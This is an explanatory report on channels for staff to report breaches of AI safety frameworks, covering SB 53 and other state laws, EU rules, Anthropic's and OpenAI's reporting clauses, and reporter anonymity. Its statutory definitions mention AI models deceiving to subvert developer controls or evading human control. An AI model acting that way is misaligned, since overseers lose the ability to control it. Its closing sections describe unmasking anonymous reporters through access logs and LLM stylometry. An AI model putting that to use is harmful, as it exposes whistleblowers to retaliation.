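# Internal channels for reporting breaches of AI safety frameworks

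## What internal reporting channels are and what the law asks of them

An internal reporting channel is a company's system for letting staff report a suspected breach or danger to someone inside the company or acting for it. Large companies in many industries run such channels for fraud, harassment and safety problems. At frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, staff also use them for a newer kind of complaint, that the company is not following its own safety framework. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Noncompliance means departing from the company's own framework, whether or not doing so also breaks a law.

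### The routes open to an employee

Suppose that, a week before a model's release, an engineer believes colleagues skipped an evaluation the framework requires before release, such as a test of how much the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The engineer could tell a manager, who may know a good reason for skipping it (an outside tester ran it last month) or may be the person who decided to skip it. The engineer could also informally ask whoever administers the framework. These ordinary conversations may well settle the matter, but they don't start a formal procedure. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) makes roughly this distinction by providing a reporting route for good-faith safety concerns that "discussion and collaboration" are not addressing.

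A formal report is a concern submitted through a named route that obliges the company to follow its review procedure. The first recipient might be a compliance officer, an executive, a board member or an outside vendor. A report is anonymous if the recipient does not know who sent it, and confidential if the recipient knows but agrees to limit who else learns the name. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters when few colleagues knew about the problem, such as a missing test, because the reporter is then easier to identify.

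The engineer could also raise the concern outside the company. An external report goes to a regulator, a legislature or another public authority, while public disclosure means telling the press or the public. The law can treat the two very differently.

Outsiders would seldom know enough to make the engineer's report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. A reader of the summary cannot tell whether the testers spent a day or a month, or whether an alarming first result led to a second, easier test. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and it sends a state office confidential summaries of its assessments of risk from models in internal use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, analyzing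 an earlier version of the bill, argued that experts who come forward need stronger protection because the models are complex and opaque and lack comprehensive oversight.

### Breach of law, breach of framework, and danger

The engineer's protection depends on what the report alleges. The simplest allegation is that the company broke the law. If the company skips the test and then publicly states that it ran the test, it has probably broken SB 53, which forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

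A breach of the framework is a different allegation. The skipped test departs from what the company promised, but while frameworks were purely voluntary, breaking such a promise did not in itself break a law. Since January 1, 2026, California has required each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, so for these companies a breach of the framework is also a breach of law. Failing to comply carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. The duty applies to the framework that the statute requires, so a company that keeps a separate voluntary safety policy may be able to depart from that policy without breaking the statute. A company can also rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. If it properly removes the test from its framework, skipping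 the test is no longer a breach, even if the model is dangerous.

Some dangers breach neither law nor framework. Suppose the team ran the test exactly as written and the model passed, but the engineer thinks the testers barely tried to draw out what the model can do. California's general whistleblower statute would not protect the engineer for reporting this, because it covers only violations of law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. SB 53 goes further and protects some employees who report that a catastrophic risk has put public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger".

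A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI object that it is very hard to calculate whether novel, probabilistic risks meet this threshold, that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short of it, and that a cyberattack under human direction falls outside the definition at any scale. They expect the wording to deter people from reporting.

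These objections are persuasive when a report alleges only danger. They matter much less to the engineer with the missing test, who needs evidence only that the framework required the test and that nobody ran it, and doesn't have to estimate deaths. A precise framework therefore makes the reporter's job easier, because under a vague one the reporter is more likely to have to argue about catastrophe.

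### What SB 53 requires of the channel

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers do not have to provide the anonymous process, but they still must not retaliate against someone for raising a concern, helping someone else to do so or taking part in an investigation.

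The California Legislature gave the right to use the process to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain thefts of model weights (the numerical parameters that make a model work). They also include a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

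It is unclear who that definition covers. LawAI point out that anyone in information security is in some sense addressing the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could include a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading could include only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risk, and the courts may have to decide. An engineer who builds the evaluations is very probably covered, but one who works on the product and merely noticed that the test results were missing might not be. LawAI think any employee who reports a violation of law through the channel should still be protected under the older general statute, but they leave open whether companies will let everyone use the channel.

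Contractors are in a worse position. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, an amendment to the bill removed them from the whistleblower protections. This gap is significant because, as LawAI notes, frontier companies often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

The process must accept reports that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the transparency act, including by violating its own framework. The reporter needs only to believe this in good faith. Protection from retaliation under the same section has a higher standard, "reasonable cause to believe" it. LawAI points out that someone can therefore properly use the anonymous channel on a sincere hunch, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation and have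 no claim under that section.

After receiving a report, the company must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. Since the reporter may be anonymous, the company needs a way to reply without knowing who they are, which a simple drop box does not provide. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This is perhaps the most useful duty in the section, because a manager who wants to suppress a report cannot lawfully keep it from the board for long.

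If a report accuses an officer or director, the duty to share it "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". The company therefore does not have to show the report to the accused officer or director, but the exception does not forbid it from doing so.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also give covered employees clear notice of these rights. It can do this by posting a permanent notice in the workplace, giving new hires equivalent notice, and periodically notifying remote workers. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure the employee acknowledges it.

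### Other American states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or to the state attorney general. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version of March 27, 2026 removed that section. The article headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* run from definitions to rulemaking authority, and none covers whistleblowers or internal reports. New York therefore adds no duty to run an internal channel, although its act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's in most other respects.

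By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on July 6, 2026, requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly disclosures. Its provisions on the internal process are almost word for word the same as California's, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes them as closely tracking California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these requirements as going beyond California's, which the text of the two statutes does not support. The Illinois act does differ in its timing, because most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to write and comply with a framework begins a year later. During 2027, a report that a company departed from its framework would therefore not obviously allege a violation of the act.

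Connecticut's version is narrower. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires a channel only for reports of catastrophic danger, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not include a model evading human control. The engineer with the missing test would have to argue that the omission created such a danger. But Connecticut is stricter than California in forbidding the company to share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

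| State | What the anonymous channel must accept | Updates to the reporter | Reports to officers and directors | Start of the channel duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Catastrophic danger; violations of the act, including breach of the framework | Monthly | Quarterly | January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois | The same, with the duty to follow a framework starting in 2028 | Monthly | Quarterly | January 1, 2027 |
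| Connecticut | Catastrophic danger only | "Reasonable updates" | Quarterly | January 1, 2027 |
| New York | No channel required | None | None | None |

The penalties for failing to run a channel are small. LawAI put the fine for violating California's whistleblower protections at up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaching the framework itself, though an employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages. Connecticut caps its penalty at $1,000 per violation. The Illinois act does not mention the channel in its list of violations that carry its civil penalty.

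### Europe

The European Union's whistleblowing law, Directive 2019/1937, applies across industries through the national laws that implement it. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days of receiving it and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. SB 53 has no deadline for acknowledgment, but it gives the reporter monthly updates rather than one answer within three months.

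The directive covers breaches of EU law, so it applies to AI safety through the EU's AI Act. It would cover a breach of a company's safety framework only to the extent that the breach also infringed EU law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a January guide for lab staff from the evaluation group METR, gives August 2026 as the date when protection becomes enforceable for employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

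The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta declined and has to show its compliance by other means.

Measure 8.3 of the chapter commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, summarizes the measure in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) and lists active internal reporting channels and an absence of retaliation among the examples of such a culture. Kodama and Chen instead read the measure as requiring signatories to maintain channels for reporting concerns and to allow staff to challenge decisions about risk. They also quote its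 two most specific promises, that signatories will inform workers of their whistleblower protection policy every year and that they will not retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. The second promise covers reports to authorities, so it offers little protection to an engineer who has told only the company. Neither promise sets a deadline for answering an internal report, so the directive's deadlines remain more useful to someone reporting a concern in Europe.

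### What the laws leave to company policy

SB 53 leaves the company to decide much of what would determine the outcome of the engineer's case. It does not define a "reasonable" process. LawAI observes that a company could give the channel to its in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. The statute prescribes no procedure for confidentiality and does not expressly bar a company from trying to work out who sent an anonymous report. It sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and gives the reporter no appeal. It also does not require the company to hold a release while it investigates, so the engineer's model could ship on schedule, weeks before the first monthly update was due.

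A company can promise more than the law requires. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, found in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI's policy does not restrict which employees may use the anonymous channel, which avoids the dispute over who is covered. In the same policy, OpenAI commits to an update within 30 days but not to monthly updates, and does not mention quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, and the statute binds it regardless of the policy. Promises that go beyond the statute are less secure. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless it explicitly creates one and the employment contract does not disclaim it, and American technology companies routinely use at-will contracts that preserve management's discretion.

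## What staff can report under each company's safety framework

The wording of a company's promises partly determines whether the engineer with the missing test can make a formal report. Some developers put a reporting clause in the safety framework itself, while others leave reporting to staff policies, which outsiders often can't read. The clauses also differ widely in what staff can report, from any worry about AI governance to an imminent threat to the public.

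### The clauses compared

Anthropic has the most detailed clause. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to a process for "anonymous or identified reports regarding potential noncompliance with this policy". Staff must be able to choose who receives their report. One option is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who carries out the policy, and another must be an executive who does not report to the RSO.

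OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the framework or about its implementation, and refers employees to the Raising Concerns Policy for the procedure. That policy, dated January 12, 2026, covers a much wider range of concerns.

Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, employees can use the company's existing reporting channels, anonymously if they wish, to raise concerns about the framework, its implementation or AI governance at Microsoft in general. An employee could therefore report that the framework itself is too weak, which Anthropic's wording does not obviously allow. In its own framework of the same month, the Abu Dhabi company G42 gave a governance board the task of investigating reports of potential noncompliance.

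xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 points outward. It mentions whistleblower protections for employees who raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. An engineer who knows only that a test is missing could hardly call that an imminent threat.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework describe how each company assesses risk and makes decisions about a model, but they don't appear to explain how an employee could report a failure in either process. Meta was still developing a protocol for staff reports in mid-2026. Until a company finishes such a protocol, its employees can't check in advance whether it will treat a missing test as reportable.

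| Company and document | Reporting clause | What it covers | Who may use it | Where it points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes | Potential noncompliance with the RSP | Anthropic staff | Inward |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) with Raising Concerns Policy (January 2026) | Yes | Noncompliance with the framework, other AI safety concerns, misconduct | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Inward, with outside authorities listed as an alternative |
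| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Yes | The framework, its implementation, AI governance in general | Employees | Inward |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Brief | Imminent threats to public safety | Employees | Government agencies |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025), Meta and Amazon (February 2025) | Apparently none | – | – | – |

SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, even if their frameworks do not mention reporting. But a reporting clause in the framework shows employees and the public that the company considers departures from the framework reportable. Without one, an engineer who notices a missing test has to work out whether it falls under a general policy that the company may have written with fraud and harassment in mind.

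### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

In version 1.0 of its framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to write a noncompliance reporting policy "as part of reaching ASL-3", the third of the AI Safety Levels at which it planned to tighten its safeguards. The policy would allow for "anonymous feedback, with an appropriate reporting chain". The clause did not specify who would receive reports, and it included no promise to investigate them or protect the reporter. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had to list deficiencies in a quarterly report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the framework.

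Anthropic made the channel a standing commitment in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Staff could now notify the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) anonymously. The company also promised a policy that would protect staff who made reports from retaliation and let them take reports about the RSO to the board. It promised to investigate any potential noncompliance, whether or not staff had reported it.

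Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added two less prominent promises. In a footnote, the company committed to pathways for staff to raise "any issues related to this policy", including the overall risk levels of its models. In a section on transparency, it said it would periodically publish information on internal reports of potential noncompliance. All of this wording remained in version 2.2, from May 2025.

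Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a rewrite of February 24, 2026, improved the reporting channel. Staff gained a choice of recipients, and the company promised to investigate "promptly" and to document each report and its findings. Under version 2, the Responsible Scaling Officer updated the board on "substantial cases of noncompliance and overall trends", and decided which cases were substantial. The board now gets quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not".

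The rewrite also removed the footnote about overall risk levels and the duty to investigate noncompliance that comes to light without a report, although Anthropic still promises regular internal reviews of its implementation. It replaced the promise to publish information on internal reports with a weaker statement that Anthropic "may provide public notice" if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Anthropic therefore no longer commits to disclosing how many people used the channel.

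A companion document, the revised RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, replaced part of the lost footnote. Anthropic (2026) announced in March on its RSP updates page that the policy gave employees a way to make informal inquiries about potential violations. This helps an engineer who isn't sure whether the RSP required the missing test, but it is less obviously useful to someone who accepts that the company followed every rule and still thinks the model is too dangerous.

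The reporting clause in version 3.4 is identical to the one in version 3.0, but a change elsewhere affects who can use it. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular security clearance were to receive the unredacted Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. The company now has to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and gives the rest of the regular-clearance staff a minimally redacted version. Its reasons, the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth, are plausible, but staff who receive the redacted version can't report errors in passages they can't see.

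### One channel for the framework, or one for everything

Anthropic's channel is deliberately narrow. When the company first published its noncompliance policy, AIWI noted that it was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Separate policies, which Anthropic had not made public, covered other violations of law and misconduct unrelated to the RSP.

That division can split a single incident into two matters that the engineer has to tell apart. If the engineer's colleagues skip a test that the RSP requires, the omission belongs in the RSP channel. If the company then falsely tells the public that it ran the test, a report of that statement may fall under one of the other policies.

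Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as voluntary and handles the requirements of statutes such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". An employee can therefore make a valid report of noncompliance under the RSP and still be unsure whether the conduct they are reporting is unlawful.

OpenAI handles nearly all reports under one policy but sorts them into two categories. It defines "Misconduct" as conduct that violates law, regulation or company policy, or that endangers health and safety in the workplace. "AI Safety Concerns" are good-faith concerns that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The first example listed is "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", and others include inadequate mitigations, gaps in red-teaming or launch procedures, and new risks from a model's capabilities.

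The list of misconduct has an overlapping entry, which covers violations of law and "intentional violations" of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. The list requires intent only for breaches of these AI policies. Under the policy's own examples, an employee who carelessly fails to keep records that are subject to a legal hold commits misconduct, but one who carelessly skips a safety test apparently does not. The general definition of misconduct could still cover the skipped test, because it includes any conduct that violates company policy.

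How OpenAI handles a report depends largely on its label. A credible misconduct report leads to an investigation, with interviews, a finding on whether someone broke a law or policy, and possibly discipline. A report labeled an AI Safety Concern leads to a review of whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information. OpenAI states that this review "is not considered a formal investigation in nature". OpenAI promises an update within 30 days only in its misconduct procedure. Someone who reports a safety concern gets a follow-up and is told that the review has ended, but the procedure sets no deadline.

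If the engineer reported the missing test as noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the compliance team could consult the experts and learn that a senior manager had approved the release knowing the test was missing. The team could then close the matter because suitable people had been involved in the decision, without determining whether the framework required the test. That would be in tension with OpenAI's 2025 promise, in the framework itself, to investigate reported noncompliance as appropriate and to take corrective action where the reports proved true.

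There is a decent case for the softer procedure, because many safety concerns are disagreements about evidence. An investigator trained to establish who did what is poorly qualified to judge whether a mitigation is strong enough. OpenAI says it prefers ordinary discussion because these questions take a lot of context to resolve. That argument is good for concerns about a model's emerging capabilities, but much weaker when the concern is whether a test is missing, which is a question of fact.

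The test of intent is also hard to apply when choosing a procedure. The engineer can see that the test results are missing, but usually can't see whether a colleague forgot the test, misread the framework or decided to ignore it. An investigation is meant to establish that, but here the choice of procedure depends on the answer.

OpenAI counts a violation of its own policies as misconduct only if it was intentional, but a violation of law counts regardless of intent. If the Preparedness Framework is the framework that California's SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow, even an accidental failure to comply with it may break the law and so count as misconduct. An employee who wants an investigation would therefore do better to allege a breach of law expressly. OpenAI also invites people to report something if they are unsure whether it is misconduct.

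### Who may report

The RSP's noncompliance clause applies to "Anthropic staff" but does not define the term. AIWI found that Anthropic had written its first published noncompliance policy specifically for employees and board members, but that research partners and organizations that evaluate models also seemed to be allowed to use the channel. If so, an outside tester who learns that the company ignored a result could report it internally.

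OpenAI is more explicit about whom its policy covers, listing employees, agents, interns, its "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to the company. This goes further than SB 53, whose whistleblower provisions leave contractors out. However, if a concern is not an emergency and does not involve OpenAI employees, members of the extended workforce, such as contractors, are to tell their primary employer first, which passes it on as appropriate. That employer may be reluctant to do so because OpenAI is its client.

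Former staff have a weaker position at both companies. OpenAI extends the policy's protections to them only in an appendix for the European Union, where the whistleblowing directive requires it. The appendix applies in member states where the company has 50 or more employees, and also covers job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and people who help a reporter. The policy's definition of who it covers does not include former employees of the San Francisco office. Anthropic promises former employees that no non-disparagement clause, a contract term against criticizing the company, will stop them from publicly raising safety concerns. However, the RSP does not expressly give them access to the internal reporting channel.

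People sometimes understand what they saw, or feel able to report it, only after they leave a company. If the company's internal channel is closed to former staff, their natural next step is to go to the press or a regulator.

### What counts as noncompliance

Reporting clauses depend on people being able to recognize noncompliance. A missing test is easy to recognize, but Anthropic's published record includes several harder cases.

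Running a required test late can breach a safety framework. Version 1.0 of the RSP called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. This was noncompliance under the policy's plain wording, and the company listed it among the instances where it fell short of "the full letter" of its requirements. It also judged that the delay posed minimal risk and had led to better evaluations. The next version clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months.

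A staff report about those three days would have been correct but nearly pointless. The rule was still valuable because anyone could check compliance by looking at the dates. After the change, an employee who thought four months was too long to go without testing a fast-improving model could no longer report the gap as noncompliance.

The same review described a less clear case. In version 1.0, Anthropic listed five tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. It offered them "as examples and as placeholders" and expected them to change. It later used different tasks without first amending the policy, and acknowledged that the ambiguous text could be read as requiring an amendment. Someone who reported this as a breach might have been right. But under versions 2.0 and 2.2, the company was to follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive wherever the policy was unintentionally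 ambiguous, and the RSO still makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Staff who report a breach of an unclear clause may therefore be asking the person who receives the report to overrule their own interpretation.

Judgments about thresholds are harder still. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A researcher might conclude from the same evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. If the right people had read the right reports before deciding, this would be a disagreement and probably not noncompliance.

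The wording of version 3.4 makes this nearly certain for the current threshold. Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that either its models could fully replace its research staff at competitive cost or AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. The company's own determination therefore triggers the threshold, and a reporter who disputes it has no independent standard to cite. The company has revised the definition twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The researcher could still report a defect in the process, for example that someone removed an unfavorable result before the chief executive and the RSO saw the assessment. Otherwise, the better route is one that accepts reports of danger, such as the channel that SB 53 requires or OpenAI's category for safety concerns.

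Sometimes a company removes a commitment before the conduct that would have breached it occurs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it had the required safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this general rule with commitments that depend on Anthropic's competitors. The company will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if, for instance, it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model.

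An employee who saw training continue without the old safeguards in January 2026 could have reported noncompliance. For the same conduct in March, the employee would first have to show that one of the competitor scenarios applied. A report made in March about conduct in January is best judged by the January rules, since otherwise a company could cure any breach by rewriting the document. However, the clause covers noncompliance with "this policy", which could be read to mean only the version in force when the report is made. Employees could also report an unapproved or unpublished revision, because Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

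Some clauses commit the company only to an attempt. Anthropic "will aim to minimize redactions" in its Risk Reports and "will work toward" a practice of outside review. An employee who finds the redactions excessive would have to show that nobody tried to limit them. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Missing a goal is therefore not noncompliance, but the next Risk Report must discuss any goals that the company failed to meet, so concealing a missed goal would be.

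### Why a looser framework leaves less to report

That last example shows a wider change in Anthropic's policy, which has partly replaced duties to act with duties to disclose. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either follow the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic can therefore depart from the safeguard without breaching the policy, provided that it reports the departure and makes a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

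One test case is a gap in Anthropic's defenses against biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were off for those chats over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

Suppose an employee had noticed the gap in the spring. To support a report, the employee could cite the RSP's plan to "maintain or improve on" existing protections, including classifiers. But the same passage allows exemptions for trusted users, and a footnote describes the plans in that part of the document as an overview of commitments made elsewhere. The company could reply that the contractors were trusted, or that its real duty was to disclose the deviation in the next Risk Report, which it later did. The employee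 could answer that an 11-month gap is hardly temporary, and that part of it must have fallen under the earlier version 2.2. Because both sides have reasonable arguments, the employee would need a lawyer's reading of the policy to know whether the channel covered the problem.

One reason for the looser drafting is that Anthropic concluded from its first year under the RSP that it needed more flexibility, partly because a rigid timetable had encouraged rushed evaluations. The company also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. And a precise rule is not necessarily useful, as the three late days showed.

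Version 3.4 still contains some firm duties, and staff can report breaches of them. An employee could report that the company had let more than six months pass between Risk Reports, shared the unredacted text with fewer than 200 colleagues, or skipped an outside review that the policy required. These are mostly failures of procedure and disclosure, so an employee who believes a safeguard is too weak has less to cite than in 2024.

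A broad reporting channel can make up for a loose framework. OpenAI's staff can report an insufficient mitigation as a safety concern even if it breaches nothing, although such reports get the softer review. Anthropic's RSP channel accepts only reports of potential noncompliance with the RSP, so whenever the company weakens a commitment, its staff can report less there.

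## Anonymity and confidentiality

An engineer who notices that a required safety test was skipped may not report it unless they can do so anonymously, even if the channel clearly covers such breaches. Companies usually use an outside vendor's software to hide where a report came from. In a small team, though, the contents of a report may still reveal who wrote it.

### One report, step by step

Anthropic takes anonymous reports through the vendor NAVEX, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). An Anthropic employee publicly described going through every step of the process except submitting a report. The employee searched the company's internal short links, found the noncompliance policy (then a two-page PDF) and followed its link to the vendor's platform. The link also worked from outside the company, so people could report from a personal device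 or after leaving, although the RSP does not expressly give former staff that right.

The form has a space for the concern and lets the reporter upload documents. After submitting it, the reporter has credentials for logging back in. In NAVEX's EthicsPoint system, these are a random number called the "Report Key" and a password that the reporter chooses, according to NAVEX's *Frequently asked questions*. The reporter and the company can then exchange messages through the platform without the company learning the reporter's name or email address. A reporter who loses either credential has to file a new report and mention the old one. People can also report by telephone to an interviewer, who types their answers into the same system.

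This arrangement makes the reporter responsible for checking for replies. Georgia Tech's case team explained in *Taking a Closer Look at EthicsPoint* (2018) that people expect a direct notification, but the team can reach an anonymous reporter only by posting a note on the platform. The first note is often a generic assurance that someone is looking into the matter, according to JD Supra's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns*. Suppose the engineer files on Monday night and the recipient asks on Wednesday which test is missing. If the engineer next logs in a week later, the model may already have been released.

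OpenAI's Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024, works in much the same way. It takes written and oral reports, and its web address belongs to a product of the same name from the vendor EQS. Harvey Mudd College, which uses that product, tells people filing reports that they will receive a case ID and choose a password, and that the college cannot recover either.

The vendor stores the report, but people at the company read it. NAVEX gives only certain people at the client company access to each report, depending on the type of violation and where it happened, and says that its system withholds a report from anyone named in it as implicated. That safeguard is weaker if the engineer writes only that "someone on the release team" skipped the test, because the system then has no name to exclude. At OpenAI, the Compliance team manages the line, and the experts it consults on safety concerns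 may well work near the person who wrote the report. The vendor may see less than they do. EQS, for example, says in *Security* that encryption prevents it from ever accessing its clients' reports.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic says in its noncompliance policy that it cannot unmask a person who reports through the hotline. OpenAI tells people who report anonymously through the Integrity Line that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". EQS says that its platform doesn't keep the internet address of the reporter's computer, the device's fingerprint (a set of settings that can distinguish one device from another) or other metadata that could identify a person.

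These promises are credible, but they cover only the hotline. If the engineer emails the RSO, talks to a manager, or messages the compliance team, the recipient knows who is reporting, so the report can be confidential but not anonymous.

The employer's own network can also reveal who made a report. In NAVEX's *FAQs*, an employee asks whether the company's server log, which lists every website a work computer visits, will identify them. NAVEX replies that EthicsPoint keeps no connection logs with internet addresses, but the employer may still keep its own log. NAVEX also suggests using a computer outside work and adds that fewer than 12% of reports arrive during business hours. On the same page, NAVEX says it is contractually committed not to pursue a reporter's identity. The other copy of its FAQ omits that sentence, so employees should check their own company's page for this commitment.

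Uploaded files can also reveal a reporter's identity, since documents often record who created or last edited them. Someone who knows the reporter could recognize their voice in a spoken report, and OpenAI's policy doesn't specify who listens to these reports. OpenAI may also ask an anonymous reporter to meet its investigators, though the reporter can refuse. In South Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment.

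For confidential reports, OpenAI promises to share information, including names, only with a limited number of people who need to know. Its appendix for the European Union goes further and promises not to disclose, beyond authorized personnel, any information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce the reporter's identity, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure. This promise is better for the engineer because it covers the details of a report as well as the name on it. But it limits only what OpenAI discloses, and a colleague could still work out the name from what they already know.

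### How colleagues can infer a name

Suppose an engineer is one of eight people who can open the folder of results from the biological-weapons tests. The engineer reports anonymously that a required test is missing. A manager who reads the report and knows nothing else has eight equally likely suspects.

The engineer, trying to be helpful, adds that the release team had agreed at a planning meeting to run the test the following week. Only two of the eight attended that meeting. The manager then checks the folder's access log and finds that one of the two opened it the evening before the report, while the other hadn't opened it for a month. The manager now has one suspect, without anyone having accessed the vendor's software.

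A manager who guesses who made a report from who opened the folder could be wrong, because a colleague who never opened it might have heard about the gap over lunch. A manager who wants to punish someone can still act on the guess without proof, and a wrong guess harms a person who never reported anything.

AI companies keep detailed logs because their model weights and research are worth stealing. In October 2024, Anthropic published security plans that included central storage of major security logs and automated detection of access to critical assets. The plans also divided access to sensitive information among small groups. Both measures make theft harder, but they also make it easier to identify someone who reports a breach. A company could reduce this conflict by requiring a second person's approval before anyone searches access logs from the period around a report, and by recording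 each search.

The ordinary discussions that OpenAI prefers, and the informal inquiries that Anthropic allows, can also reveal who filed a later report. If the engineer asks in a team meeting why the test is missing, gets a poor answer and then reports it anonymously, everyone at the meeting will suspect the engineer.

NAVEX warns reporters not to reveal their identity with phrases such as "In my 33 years". This advice helps with personal details, but not when the concern itself identifies the reporter. The Anthropic employee who described the hotline acknowledged that if only one person could have made a particular report, the company could do little for that person beyond promising not to retaliate.

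### Identifying a writer by style

Even if a report contains no identifying details and the engineer who wrote it opened no unusual files, the writing style could still identify them. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is much older than language models. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey, cites earlier work that picked the right author from 50 candidates over 90% of the time, given several thousand words. It also notes that employers hold many emails, memos and reports written by their staff. Few hotline reports run to thousands of words, and their short length once gave reporters some protection.

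Language models need less text to identify an author. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2024 method that used the open model Llama3-70B to choose among ten candidate authors, given one writing sample from each. It chose correctly about 85% of the time on film reviews and blog posts. Identifying one of the eight colleagues would be a similar task, though reports about a missing test probably differ less in style than personal blogs do.

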